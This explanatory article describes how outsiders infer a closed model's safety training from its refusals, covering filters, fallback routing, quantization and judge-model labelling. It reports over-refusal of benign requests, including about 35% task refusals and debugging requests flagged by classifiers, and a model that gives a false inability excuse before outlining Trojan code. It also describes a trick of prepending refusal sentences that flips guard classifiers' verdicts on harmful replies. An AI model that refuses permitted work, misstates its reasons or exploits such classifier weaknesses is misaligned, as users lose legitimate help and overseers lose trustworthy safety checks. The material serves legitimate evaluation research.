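# Inferring a closed model's safety fine-tuning from its refusal patterns

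## How models are taught to refuse, and what an outsider can see

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests. Safety fine-tuning is the part of that training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer doesn't publish its training data or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). An outsider can still record what the model declines, in what words and under what conditions, and try to infer the safety fine-tuning that produced those refusals. This inference depends on knowing what such training usually looks like.

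### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … A refusal comes out of the same process as any other reply. When a model refuses a request, most of its probability is on replies that open with something like "I can't help with that". If those replies have a total probability of 70%, about three in ten people who send the same words will get an answer.

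In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability p of each actual next token (formally, to reduce the sum of −log p over the text). A training record at this stage is plain text, such as "Most landlords ask for a reference from the previous landlord before they sign a lease." The resulting model continues documents. Given a request for a fake landlord's reference, it might write the letter or add three more similar requests. It might also produce a refusal, because the web now contains many chatbot transcripts.

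Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on different text. Each record pairs a request with the reply the developer wants. One might hold the request "Write a reference from a landlord I never had" and the reply "I can't write as a landlord who doesn't exist, but I can help you explain why you have no rental history." The model learns whether to refuse and how to phrase the reply together, so the phrasing can carry some trace of the training data.

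Preference training uses records that each hold a request, two replies and a mark on the better reply. For example, a rater might mark the reply about rental history as better than a bare "No." In the older form, the developer first trains a second network, called a reward model, to score replies. It models the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b as σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where x is the request, r is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then writes its own replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

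Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a reward model. It minimises −log σ(β[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))]), where a is the preferred reply, b the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, and β a constant that controls how closely π must stay to π₀. This raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Neither method needs a written rule. If the raters disliked anything that resembled fraud, the model learns that preference from their choices.

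Developers also train models to follow written rules. A training record can then consist of a request and a rule, with no reply. For example, it could pair the landlord request with the rule "Do not help a user deceive a third party; offer an honest alternative." The model writes a reply, a grader (often another model) checks it against the rule, and the grade becomes the reward. Rule-based rewards and safe completions are variants of this method. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe training towards written standards, though neither explains the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reasoning with helping the company's models follow "specific guidelines and model policies". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution.

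Real models go through several of these stages. Tulu 3 is a useful example because its makers published the data. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes its training as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on mostly synthetic comparisons, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code. The safety data span 36 topics in ten categories. Some of these have little to do with harm. One category covers requests that treat the model as a person, for example by asking about its preferences.

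### What the outsider sees and wants

Let D be the training data and O the objective, which is whatever the training rewarded, such as closeness to example replies, a reward model's score, or a grade against a rule. Training on D with objective O produces a model. That model, running inside a service, produces R, its refusal behaviour across every request anyone could send. The outsider sees a sample of R, perhaps a few thousand replies, and tries to infer D and O from it.

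More queries improve the sample, but different trainings can still lead to the same refusals. Suppose one developer writes 500 example refusals of requests to forge letters, while another writes a rule against deceiving third parties and has no forged letters in its data. Both models may decline the same requests. In Bayesian terms, P(D, O | sample) is proportional to P(sample | D, O) · P(D, O). If two candidate trainings make the sample equally likely, only prior knowledge of how developers work can favour one of them, unless somebody thinks of a request on which the two models would differ.

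*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an example from that September. A researcher and a molecular biologist, Joshua Quick, asked six models to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples, which is a step in sequencing the microbes in those samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) did the work.

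There are four things to ask about that refusal, and discussions of refusals often run them together.

- What does the model do? That is a matter of behaviour: how often Opus 5.5 declines this request and others like it. Repeated queries can answer it.
- Which part of the service does it? bede.im quotes a notice from Opus 5.5 that its "safeguards flagged this session". That sounds like a filter around the model, though a notice alone doesn't settle the point.
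- What did the training reward? If the refusal came from the model itself, the training may have rewarded caution about anything close to work on pathogens, or penalised a harmful answer far more than a needless refusal.
- What did the data contain? There may have been records about breaking open cells. There may have been none, and the refusal spread from records about something else.

A refusal can come from the service around the model as well as from its safety fine-tuning, and an outsider who overlooks this can misjudge the fine-tuning. The service includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see), filters, routing to other models, and whichever version the developer has deployed. OpenAI describes its safety approach as layers, with refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. Anthropic offers one set of weights under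 two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Few outsiders can compare the two, but if Fable declined a task that Mythos performed, the difference would have to lie outside the weights, and so outside the safety fine-tuning.

Even a refusal that comes from the weights may depend on who is asking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. This boundary is the region where small changes to a request turn an answer into a refusal. Someone who sends a thousand sensitive requests from one account could be flagged and end up measuring the more conservative boundary.

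This matters to biologists who cannot get ordinary work done and to outside evaluators, whose scores depend on it. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* covers several tests of Claude Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of tasks. Science questions set off a "cybersecurity or biology" flag, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry but not in the reply, so anyone who read only the replies would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Which set is fairer depends partly on whether the refusals come from the model or from a filter that some customers can have relaxed.

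DeepSeek-R1-70B is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with further training for reasoning. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party in a pattern consistent with deliberate tuning. Such tuning is much easier to infer when researchers can compare a model with the one it was built from, because differences between the two point to the later training. Researchers can seldom make this comparison for closed models.

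### What developers disclose

As of late 2026, an outsider can read much about how the leading models are meant to behave and how they score on benchmarks, but very little about the data used to train them to refuse. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, so the intended behaviour is partly public. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also reports how safely the model handles difficult requests and how often it over-refuses, which means declining a harmless or legitimate request. OpenAI ran its benchmarks of challenging requests without the system-level safeguards, which is helpful because ordinary users never use the model without them. But the card describes data and training in only two short paragraphs and includes no example refusals. Anthropic describes post-training in one sentence and adds that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation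 and adversarial testing.

Disclosure laws have revealed little about safety training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models in the European Union must complete a standard template on training content. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions safety training examples only through the word "safety" in a list of purposes for synthetic data. It also reports that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so a stock phrase in Astra's refusals could have come from an older model without anyone having written it for Astra.

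Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text but does not specify what the preferences were. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded that summary C for transparency and D+ for usefulness in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" under twelve headings, none of which covers what the training rewarded. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset in response, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert, *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The developer xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law forces it to give up trade secrets.

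Broader surveys also find limited disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Some audits do not cover refusal training. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), for example, covers 41 model entries from 17 families but counts only disclosures about pretraining, excluding preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

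Rager and colleagues attribute the secrecy to competition and legal exposure. They say preference data remain largely undocumented even for models with public weights, such as Llama. Tulu and Olmo are exceptions. Their open data allow a known-answer test, in which a researcher tries an inference method on one of these models and scores the result against its documented training.

### An early attempt on ChatGPT

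Outsiders have to study a closed model through its replies, which they can measure in four ways. First, they can examine the wording of refusals, which may repeat phrases from the training examples. This is easiest to see when a model uses a refusal template, a fixed or nearly fixed formula. Second, they can map category coverage, the set of topics, request types and languages in which the model refuses, which suggests what the training data or rules covered. Third, they can locate the refusal boundary with matched prompts, which differ only in the feature being tested. Fourth, they can measure how much a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply, since safety training has little effect beyond them in some models.

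An early study of ChatGPT relied on the first two. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) gave the model 1,706 prompts and labelled the replies by hand. Of the prompts, 985 came from a Quora collection of sincere and "insincere" questions, where the insincere ones were meant to shock or to state an opinion. Another 700 came from templates, such as a request for a poem praising a named American political figure, and 21 came from a newspaper article that alleged bias.

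The researchers planned to use two labels, compliance and refusal, but ended up with eight. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright. In 215 cases ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, in 61 it contradicted an assumption in the prompt, in 21 it disclaimed the answer it went on to give, and in 3 it lectured the user. This grouping is debatable, since a reply that corrects a false premise is arguably an answer. Counting only outright rejections would cut the number of refusals almost in half.

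Reuter and Schulze then trained two kinds of classifier. The refusal classifier labeled ChatGPT's replies as refusals or not. The best version, built on Google's language model BERT, was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 62% for labeling every reply "complied". A much simpler method, logistic regression on n-grams (sequences of one to three words), reached 90.6%. Its strongest signs of refusal included "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model", so ChatGPT in 2023 evidently used a small set of phrases to refuse.

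The prompt classifier predicted refusals from the question alone, which is harder than recognising them in the replies. To get enough training data, the pair used the refusal classifier to label the replies to 10,000 more Quora questions. The prompt classifier's accuracy on the hand-labelled Quora questions was 75.9%, only about seven points better than guessing "complied" every time. That guess would have been right in about 69% of cases, because ChatGPT complied with 93% of the roughly 400 sincere questions in the sample and 53% of the roughly 600 insincere ones.

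The n-grams that best predicted refusal included "trump", "girls", "men", "indians", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" predicted compliance. This list partly reflects the questions people ask on Quora, so it is not a direct guide to OpenAI's training data. Reuter and Schulze noticed that many of the insincere questions dealt with regional, caste and religious prejudice in India, which may be the only reason "indians" is on the list. They said they could not tell whether ChatGPT avoided controversial figures or whether questions about such figures tended to be ones it would refuse anyway. In one matched pair among their examples, ChatGPT told a joke about men but declined to tell one about women, which is stronger evidence, though only a single case.

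Reuter and Schulze attributed the refusals to fine-tuning, and suggested that it was how the views of individual engineers and company policies entered the model. They may well have been right, but they could not observe the choices that engineers or the company made. They had no training records and no version of ChatGPT without the fine-tuning, and they did not test whether another part of the service produced some of the refusals. For future work, they proposed running the same analysis on successive snapshots of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's API then offered, to see whether the predictors of refusal changed between releases.

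## Collecting replies and establishing what refused

On some services, the developer's API, the interface through which programs send requests, can return a stop reason, an error code and the name of the model that answered, as well as the text. An outsider who keeps all of this can often tell whether the model itself or the service around it refused a request. They can then compile the model's refusals into a refusal map, a record of which requests the model declines, how often and in what words.

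### Fixing the conditions

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran into most of the practical problems. In August 2026 Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By outside labels, 5,914 were benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Each model received every prompt once, in a fresh conversation, for a total of 45,984 conversations. Fresh conversations matter because if a model has just refused one request, that refusal is part of the input for the next, and the reply no longer measures the second prompt alone.

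All six models had the same two-sentence system prompt, which asked for a helpful assistant and a conversational tone. An outside researcher has to decide what system prompt to use, if any, since an app such as claude.ai adds its own and an API request may have none. The wording needs care because, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, telling a recent Claude model to write out its reasoning in a scratchpad can set off a filter, even if the instruction is in the system prompt. A researcher who added that instruction to every request could fill a refusal map with blocks unrelated to the topics under test.

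Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Jordan left it at each developer's default, which is what ordinary users get. At temperature zero, the service always picks the most probable token, so a model that refuses a prompt 70% of the time would probably appear to refuse it every time. Defaults differ between developers. When Jordan compared pairs of GPT-5.6 sol's replies to the same item under the same conditions, 23.3% of the pairs were byte-for-byte identical, compared with under 0.7% for the Anthropic and Google models. Jordan thinks this suggests that GPT-5.6 sol's sampling is nearly deterministic, in which case repeating a prompt reveals little about the model's probabilities.

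The record should include the date as well as the model's name. Only one of the six models, GPT-5 mini, had an identifier tied to a dated snapshot. The other five names refer to whatever version the developer is serving at the time, so anyone who repeats the screen next year may be testing different models. The record should also include the prompt's language, and a translation counts as a new prompt, because a model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another.

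Length limits can make a reply look like a refusal when the model didn't refuse. OpenAI's models use part of their token allowance on reasoning that the user never sees. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 sol could return no visible text when the allowance was below 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 mini could do the same below 2,048. In a log that keeps only text, such a reply looks like a block. Jordan allowed 4,096 tokens in the screen and counted any reply that hit the limit with fewer than 400 visible characters as a failed call.

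One reply per prompt can't show whether a model refuses consistently or only sometimes. Jordan sent each refused prompt outside the harmful set four more times, and most of the refusals held. For Opus 5, 30 of 297 prompts (10.1%) drew both a refusal and an answer. That share was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan treats these as order-of-magnitude figures because they depend on the rule for handling replies with disputed labels. Under different defensible rules, GPT-5.6 sol's share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%.

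Resending only the refused prompts also misses part of the refusal boundary. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, the chance of at least one refusal in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, the model answers on the first try four times in five, and Jordan's procedure would then never return to that prompt. Five tries would catch a refusal 67% of the time. Repeating a random sample of the answered prompts would show how many such cases there are. Estimating a single prompt's refusal rate precisely takes many more tries, though. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.5 is 22 percentage points after five tries and still 10 after 25.

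It is safest to store each response whole, including its stop reason, error code, policy category, token counts and the name of the model that answered, because the text alone leaves out the best evidence of where a refusal came from. On Anthropic's API, a request that a filter blocks before any output comes back as a success, with HTTP status 200, an empty reply and the stop reason "refusal", so a script that checks only for errors will miss it. Despite its name, this stop reason marks a filter's decision, while a refusal that Claude writes itself has the same stop reason as an ordinary reply. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a final refusal by the same filters as "content_filter".

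### Which layer refused

The access path is the model and everything between it and the user. On a large commercial service, a refusal can start at several points. The service adds a system prompt, which may tell the model to decline certain topics. An input filter, usually a smaller model trained to classify text, can block the request. The model itself may write a refusal. An output filter checks the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. A router may send the request to a different model, which answers or refuses in its own way.

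Jordan used stop reasons, policy error codes and block reasons to tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter had refused. Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts to Opus 5 (10.4%), and 517 of those 794 were labelled benign. Opus 5 itself wrote 790 refusals, so half of the refusals a user would have seen came from the filter. GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks and the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Jordan logged only four output-filter events in the whole screen.

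OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 prompts that look harmful but are labeled benign. The filter blocked 17.4% of them, and Opus 5 wrote refusals to another 6.2%, so about 74% of its apparent over-refusal came from the filter. The table gives Jordan's figures for this and three other benchmarks. The last column divides the written refusals by the share of prompts that the filter did not block.

| Benchmark | Blocked by the filter | Refused by Opus 5 | Refused, out of unblocked prompts |
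|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| FalseReject (benign) | 13.0% | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| PHTest (controversial part) | 12.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 91.3% |

Comparisons between models depend on whether filter blocks are counted as refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 wrote fewer refusals than any of the other five models; GPT-5 mini refused 25.9% of the prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8%. With the blocks added, Opus 5 has the third-highest rate. On HarmBench, leaving out the blocks makes Opus 5's safety training look much weaker than Haiku 4.5's, because Opus 5 refused only 59.7% of the prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4%. But the filter had already removed a third of the prompts sent to Opus 5, which refused about 91% of the rest.

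Even the last column is a rough correction, because nobody saw how Opus 5 would have responded to the blocked prompts. Its own refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard would be 6.2% if it had answered them all and 23.6% if it had refused them all. The 7.5% in the table assumes that blocked and unblocked prompts are alike, which they probably aren't, since the filter blocks the prompts that look most dangerous. For inferring safety fine-tuning, the right entry for a blocked prompt is "not observed".

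Filters and models also refuse for different reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It lists training the model to decline dangerous requests as a separate defence. A new classifier from the end of June 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An outsider who attributed those refusals to the model might conclude that Anthropic had trained it to refuse some debugging requests.

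A filter can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Refusal maps of Fable 5 from July and late August would differ widely on biology, but this would not be evidence that the model's own training had changed. The blocks are still evidence about the classifier's rules and training data.

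Filters also complicate comparisons between products. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's filters blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more readily than Opus 5's. If Fable 5.1 seems more cautious than Opus 5, part of the difference may come from the filters.

It is harder to tell when a system prompt caused a refusal, because no stop reason or error code marks it. For example, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 reports that the new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of its child safety behaviour needed improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and left the training fix for later models. The same weights could therefore give different replies on claude.ai and through the API. Sending the same prompts both ways is the most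 direct check, although the app and the API may also have different filters.

### Requests that another model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 handled it and the user got a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes on harmless requests. That average is a poor guide for a refusal study, because its prompts are largely sensitive. At launch, most requests related to biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

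When a prompt to Fable 5 is blocked, the result a researcher sees depends on where they sent it. In the apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 is automatic. On the API, Anthropic left fallback off by default, so the request came back blocked, with a reason and a category. Developers could turn fallback on and get Opus 4.8's answer with a record of the switch. One refusal map of Fable 5 could therefore show a prompt as answered while another shows it as blocked, even though the model is the same.

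If the classifier catches a share b of the prompts on a topic, the refusal rate observed in the app is r = b · r₄.₈ + (1 − b) · r_F, where r₄.₈ is Opus 4.8's refusal rate on the caught prompts and r_F is Fable 5's rate on the rest. When b is 0.9, a ten-point difference in Fable 5's own rate changes the observed rate by only one point. A biology map made through the app in June would have been almost entirely a map of Opus 4.8. By August 7 the fallback model was Opus 5, so the same procedure would have mapped Opus 5 instead.

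Turning fallback off avoids most of this but leaves more missing entries. With fallback on, repeating a prompt can measure the wrong model. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's API may send later requests in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The API identifies the conversation by a hash of its contents, so an identical prompt sent again within the hour may match and go to the fallback model too. Streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, can also mix text from two models. If a classifier interrupts one halfway, the fallback model continues from the text already written, and the finished reply can read as if one model wrote it. The response marks the join, but a text-only log omits the mark.

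For a few days in June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that left no record outsiders could see. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which described measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Users got no notice, and no other model took over. A vague answer about pretraining pipelines could have come from this safeguard or from safety fine-tuning, and an outsider could not have told which from the text or metadata. AI researchers knew to object because Anthropic had disclosed the measures in the system card. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason, and Willison reported its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Without such a disclosure, an outsider can't assume that a reply was unaffected by a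 safeguard just because it shows no trace of one.

### One model at two precisions

Even when no filter or router intervenes, the model that refuses may have slightly different weights from the one the developer tested. The search company Perplexity made R1-1776-70B by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship. Rager and colleagues ran a topic crawler on two versions of R1-1776-70B. One stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The other was quantized, meaning its weights were rounded to fewer bits (here 8) so that the model needs less memory to run. The 8-bit version refused ten topic clusters that the bf16 version answered, including human rights, the Chinese political system and the Covid-19 pandemic. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the bf16 version reasoned about the protests and described them, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and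 wrote that it could not answer.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development but served the 8-bit version through its API. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Perplexity had trained the model to stop refusing, but rounding the weights brought back the earlier model's behaviour. An outsider testing the API that spring could have correctly traced the refusals to the weights rather than a filter, then wrongly inferred that Perplexity had trained the model to refuse. This is a single case and may be unusual, but users of a closed model generally can't see at what precision the developer serves it, so they can't rule out the same thing there. Rager and colleagues recommend auditing the final deployed model. That is the right target for anyone who wants to know what users will encounter, but it provides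 less direct evidence about training.

### Labelling the replies

After setting the blocks aside, the researcher must decide which of the remaining replies are refusals. Reuter and Schulze used eight labels, while Jordan used a three-step scale of "complied", "partial" and "refused", plus a fourth label, "clarify", for replies that ask a necessary question before doing anything. A "partial" reply gives some of what the user asked for and withholds or hedges the rest.

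Most of Jordan's written instructions deal with hard cases. An answer that adds warnings or reframes the same task is labelled "complied". An offer to do a different task is labelled "refused", as when the user asks for a fake review and gets marketing tips. A reply that corrects a question's false premise is labelled "complied", because the user has received the right information. If the user wanted a piece of writing and didn't get it, the label is "refused", whatever the reason given. Under these rules, some of the false-premise replies that Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals would probably be labelled "complied".

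Labeling 45,984 replies by hand is impractical, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that labels other models' replies. Jordan gave each reply to two judges, neither from the developer of the model under test, and showed them only the request and the reply. A judge from the same developer may have learned the same standards as the model under test, and so accept a hedged answer as a full one. In the screen, a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges labeled it one. When Gemini was used as a judge, its safety filter sometimes returned an empty string instead of a label, so Jordan tried again with shorter excerpts and recorded a missing label if those failed.

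To check the judges, Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, choosing mostly kinds that seemed likely to cause mistakes, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual keywords. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and their shared label matched Jordan's on 81 of those (91%). In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges marked the reply as declined, while Jordan read it as compliance. A refusal map based on these labels may therefore overcount refusals somewhat. Jordan was the only human reader in this check and also wrote the rules.

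Raw agreement overstates how reliable judges are when most replies are of one kind, because two judges who label nearly everything "complied" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), corrects for this. Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each judge assigned labels at random in the same proportions as it actually used. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

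On a smaller set of prompts that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, Jordan's judges agreed on 86.1% of GPT-5.6 sol's replies and 85.0% of GPT-5 mini's, but kappa was 0.21 for GPT-5.6 sol and 0.63 for GPT-5 mini. These figures imply chance agreement of about 82% for GPT-5.6 sol, which means that most of its replies got the same label, and about 60% for GPT-5 mini. PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half and so equals twice the observed agreement minus one, is 0.72 for GPT-5.6 sol and 0.70 for GPT-5 mini. A study that reports only one of these statistics can make the same pair of judges look good or poor. GPT-5.6 sol's figures also rest on just 36 replies.

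The easiest way to label replies is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that". In Jordan's screen, this overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals and undercounted Opus 5's, compared with the judges' labels. GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of the prompts by phrase matching but 20.9% according to the judges, because it often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5 refused 7.0% by phrase matching but 11.5% according to the judges (excluding prompts that the filter blocked), because it opens its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate is therefore almost five times Opus 5's by phrase matching, but less than twice as high by the judges' labels.

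In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested a phrase list on 50 hand-labelled replies to harmful instructions. The list had an accuracy of 0.68. It correctly labelled every answer but only 36% of the refusals. A guard model, a classifier trained to flag harmful text, had an accuracy of 0.86 and correctly labelled 84% of the refusals. These accuracies are consistent with an even split of 25 refusals and 25 answers. With that split, relabelling one refusal would change either percentage by four points.

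Reuter and Schulze's classifier, based on short word sequences, did much better on ChatGPT, but it was trained on ChatGPT's replies. A list that works for one model can fail on another whose refusals are worded differently, or on a later version of the same model.

Guard models have a related weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in one training set, WildGuardMix, are labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, whatever follows it. The researchers added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful replies. With WildGuard-7B, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the replies. Control sentences, such as a remark about the capital of France, did so for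 0.7%. Two guards trained on more varied safe replies changed their verdicts for about 5%, close to their rates with the control sentences.

Five of the nine guards in the study also label each reply as compliance or refusal, the label a refusal map needs. Depending on the guard, at least one of the added sentences changed that label from compliance to refusal for between 13% and 52% of the harmful replies, even though each reply still contained the full harmful answer. GPT-5 mini tends to open with a refusal phrase and then answer, much like these altered replies, so a guard might mislabel its answers as refusals, as the phrase list did.

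Feng and colleagues did not test general-purpose judges with written instructions like Jordan's, which tell the judge to classify a reply by its content. Jordan's judges tended to see refusals where Jordan saw answers, which suggests that they may also be misled by an opening apology. A hand-labelled sample should therefore include many replies that apologize and then help, and many that refuse without apologizing.

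### Signs that a filter refused

These signs are listed roughly from strongest to weakest. The hidden safeguard on Fable 5 would have shown none of the first four, and a refusal caused by a system prompt wouldn't either.

- The reply has no text, and the response carries a stop reason, error code or block reason that the developer reserves for its filters. Zero output tokens point the same way. An empty reply with many output tokens more likely ran out of its allowance during hidden reasoning.
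- The response names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio" on Anthropic's API. Some blocks there have no category, so a blank doesn't clear the filter.
- The model named in the response isn't the one that the outsider asked for, or the record of attempts includes a fallback. Any text, including a refusal, may then be the other model's.
- The reply breaks off in mid-sentence, well short of the length limit. An output filter may have stopped it, though a network fault can look similar until one checks the stop reason.
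- The same weights answer the prompt on another access path, as Mythos 5 might for a vetted user when Fable 5 blocks it. The two paths need the same system prompt for this comparison to point to a filter.
- Refusals on one topic rise or fall sharply while the model's name stays the same, as with Fable 5 and biology in August 2026. A new version of the model behind an undated name could do this too, so the developer's announcements for that week are worth reading.
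- Unrelated requests get the same notice word for word, especially one that mentions "safeguards", like the notice from Opus 5.5 that bede.im quoted. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a fixed formula, so identical wording is weak evidence unless the metadata agree.

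## Reading the wording of refusals

After setting aside blocks by filters, an outsider can examine how the model words its own refusals. Some models use one stock sentence, called a refusal template, in nearly all their refusals, while others write a new explanation each time. Templates are easy to find and probably reflect text in the model's training data, but that text may not have been part of its safety fine-tuning.

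### Counting forms and coding reasons

The researcher needs several hundred refusals from one model, on varied topics and under fixed conditions. The first step is to group near-identical replies. One simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two replies share divided by the number that appear in either. "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" has eight distinct words. Adding "but" after the comma makes nine, so the two versions score 8/9, or 0.89, and a threshold of 0.8 would put them in one group. Longer refusals often share only an opening, so it helps to group replies separately by their first five or six words.

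The share of the most common form is the size of the largest group divided by the number of refusals. With 300 refusals and a true share of 72%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for most comparisons between models.

Next, the researcher classifies each refusal by the reason the model gives. A model asked to write a reference from a landlord the user never had could decline without a reason ("I can't help with that"), claim to be unable to help ("I have no record of your tenancy"), cite its developer's policy ("My guidelines don't allow false references") or object on ethical grounds ("This would deceive the new landlord"). The researcher also notes any additions, such as an apology, an offer of an alternative or a moral judgement of the request.

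In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a codebook with rules for cases that are hard to classify. "As an AI" doesn't count as a reason. If a reply gives two reasons, the coder uses the one closest to the words that decline the request. A moral judgement has to condemn the request, so "this is inappropriate" qualifies but "this involves sexual content" doesn't.

The stated reason for a refusal can be false. In one of the codebook's examples, the open-weight model Zephyr declines to share code for a Trojan horse on the grounds that it can't write code, then outlines the steps anyway. An annotator should record the reason as inability, but nobody should infer from it that Zephyr couldn't program.

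### Sixteen models on the same 200 prompts

Li and colleagues used this codebook to compare 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team. Four of the 16 are models already on the list, run again with reasoning mode switched on. The 200 harmful prompts covered 14 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice. The SORRY-Bench safety benchmark supplied 132 of them, and the other 68 came from real conversations between users and chatbots. Of the 3,200 replies, 77% were refusals, 21% complied fully or partly, and 2% were filter blocks, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

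Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies. They agreed on every reply's action and reason, and almost always on the additions (average kappa 0.953). They had refined the codebook together over three pilot rounds, so new coders would probably agree less. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then labelled the full set. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.86 for both action and reason and 0.93 for apologies, but only 0.59 for "normative suggestions", where the model recommends a more ethical course. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions the humans had marked. The figures for reasons and apologies are therefore more reliable than those for subtler kinds of moralising.

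On average, the models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited a policy in 6% and cited inability in 1%. The models differed widely, as the table shows for ten of them. All figures are percentages of each model's own refusals.

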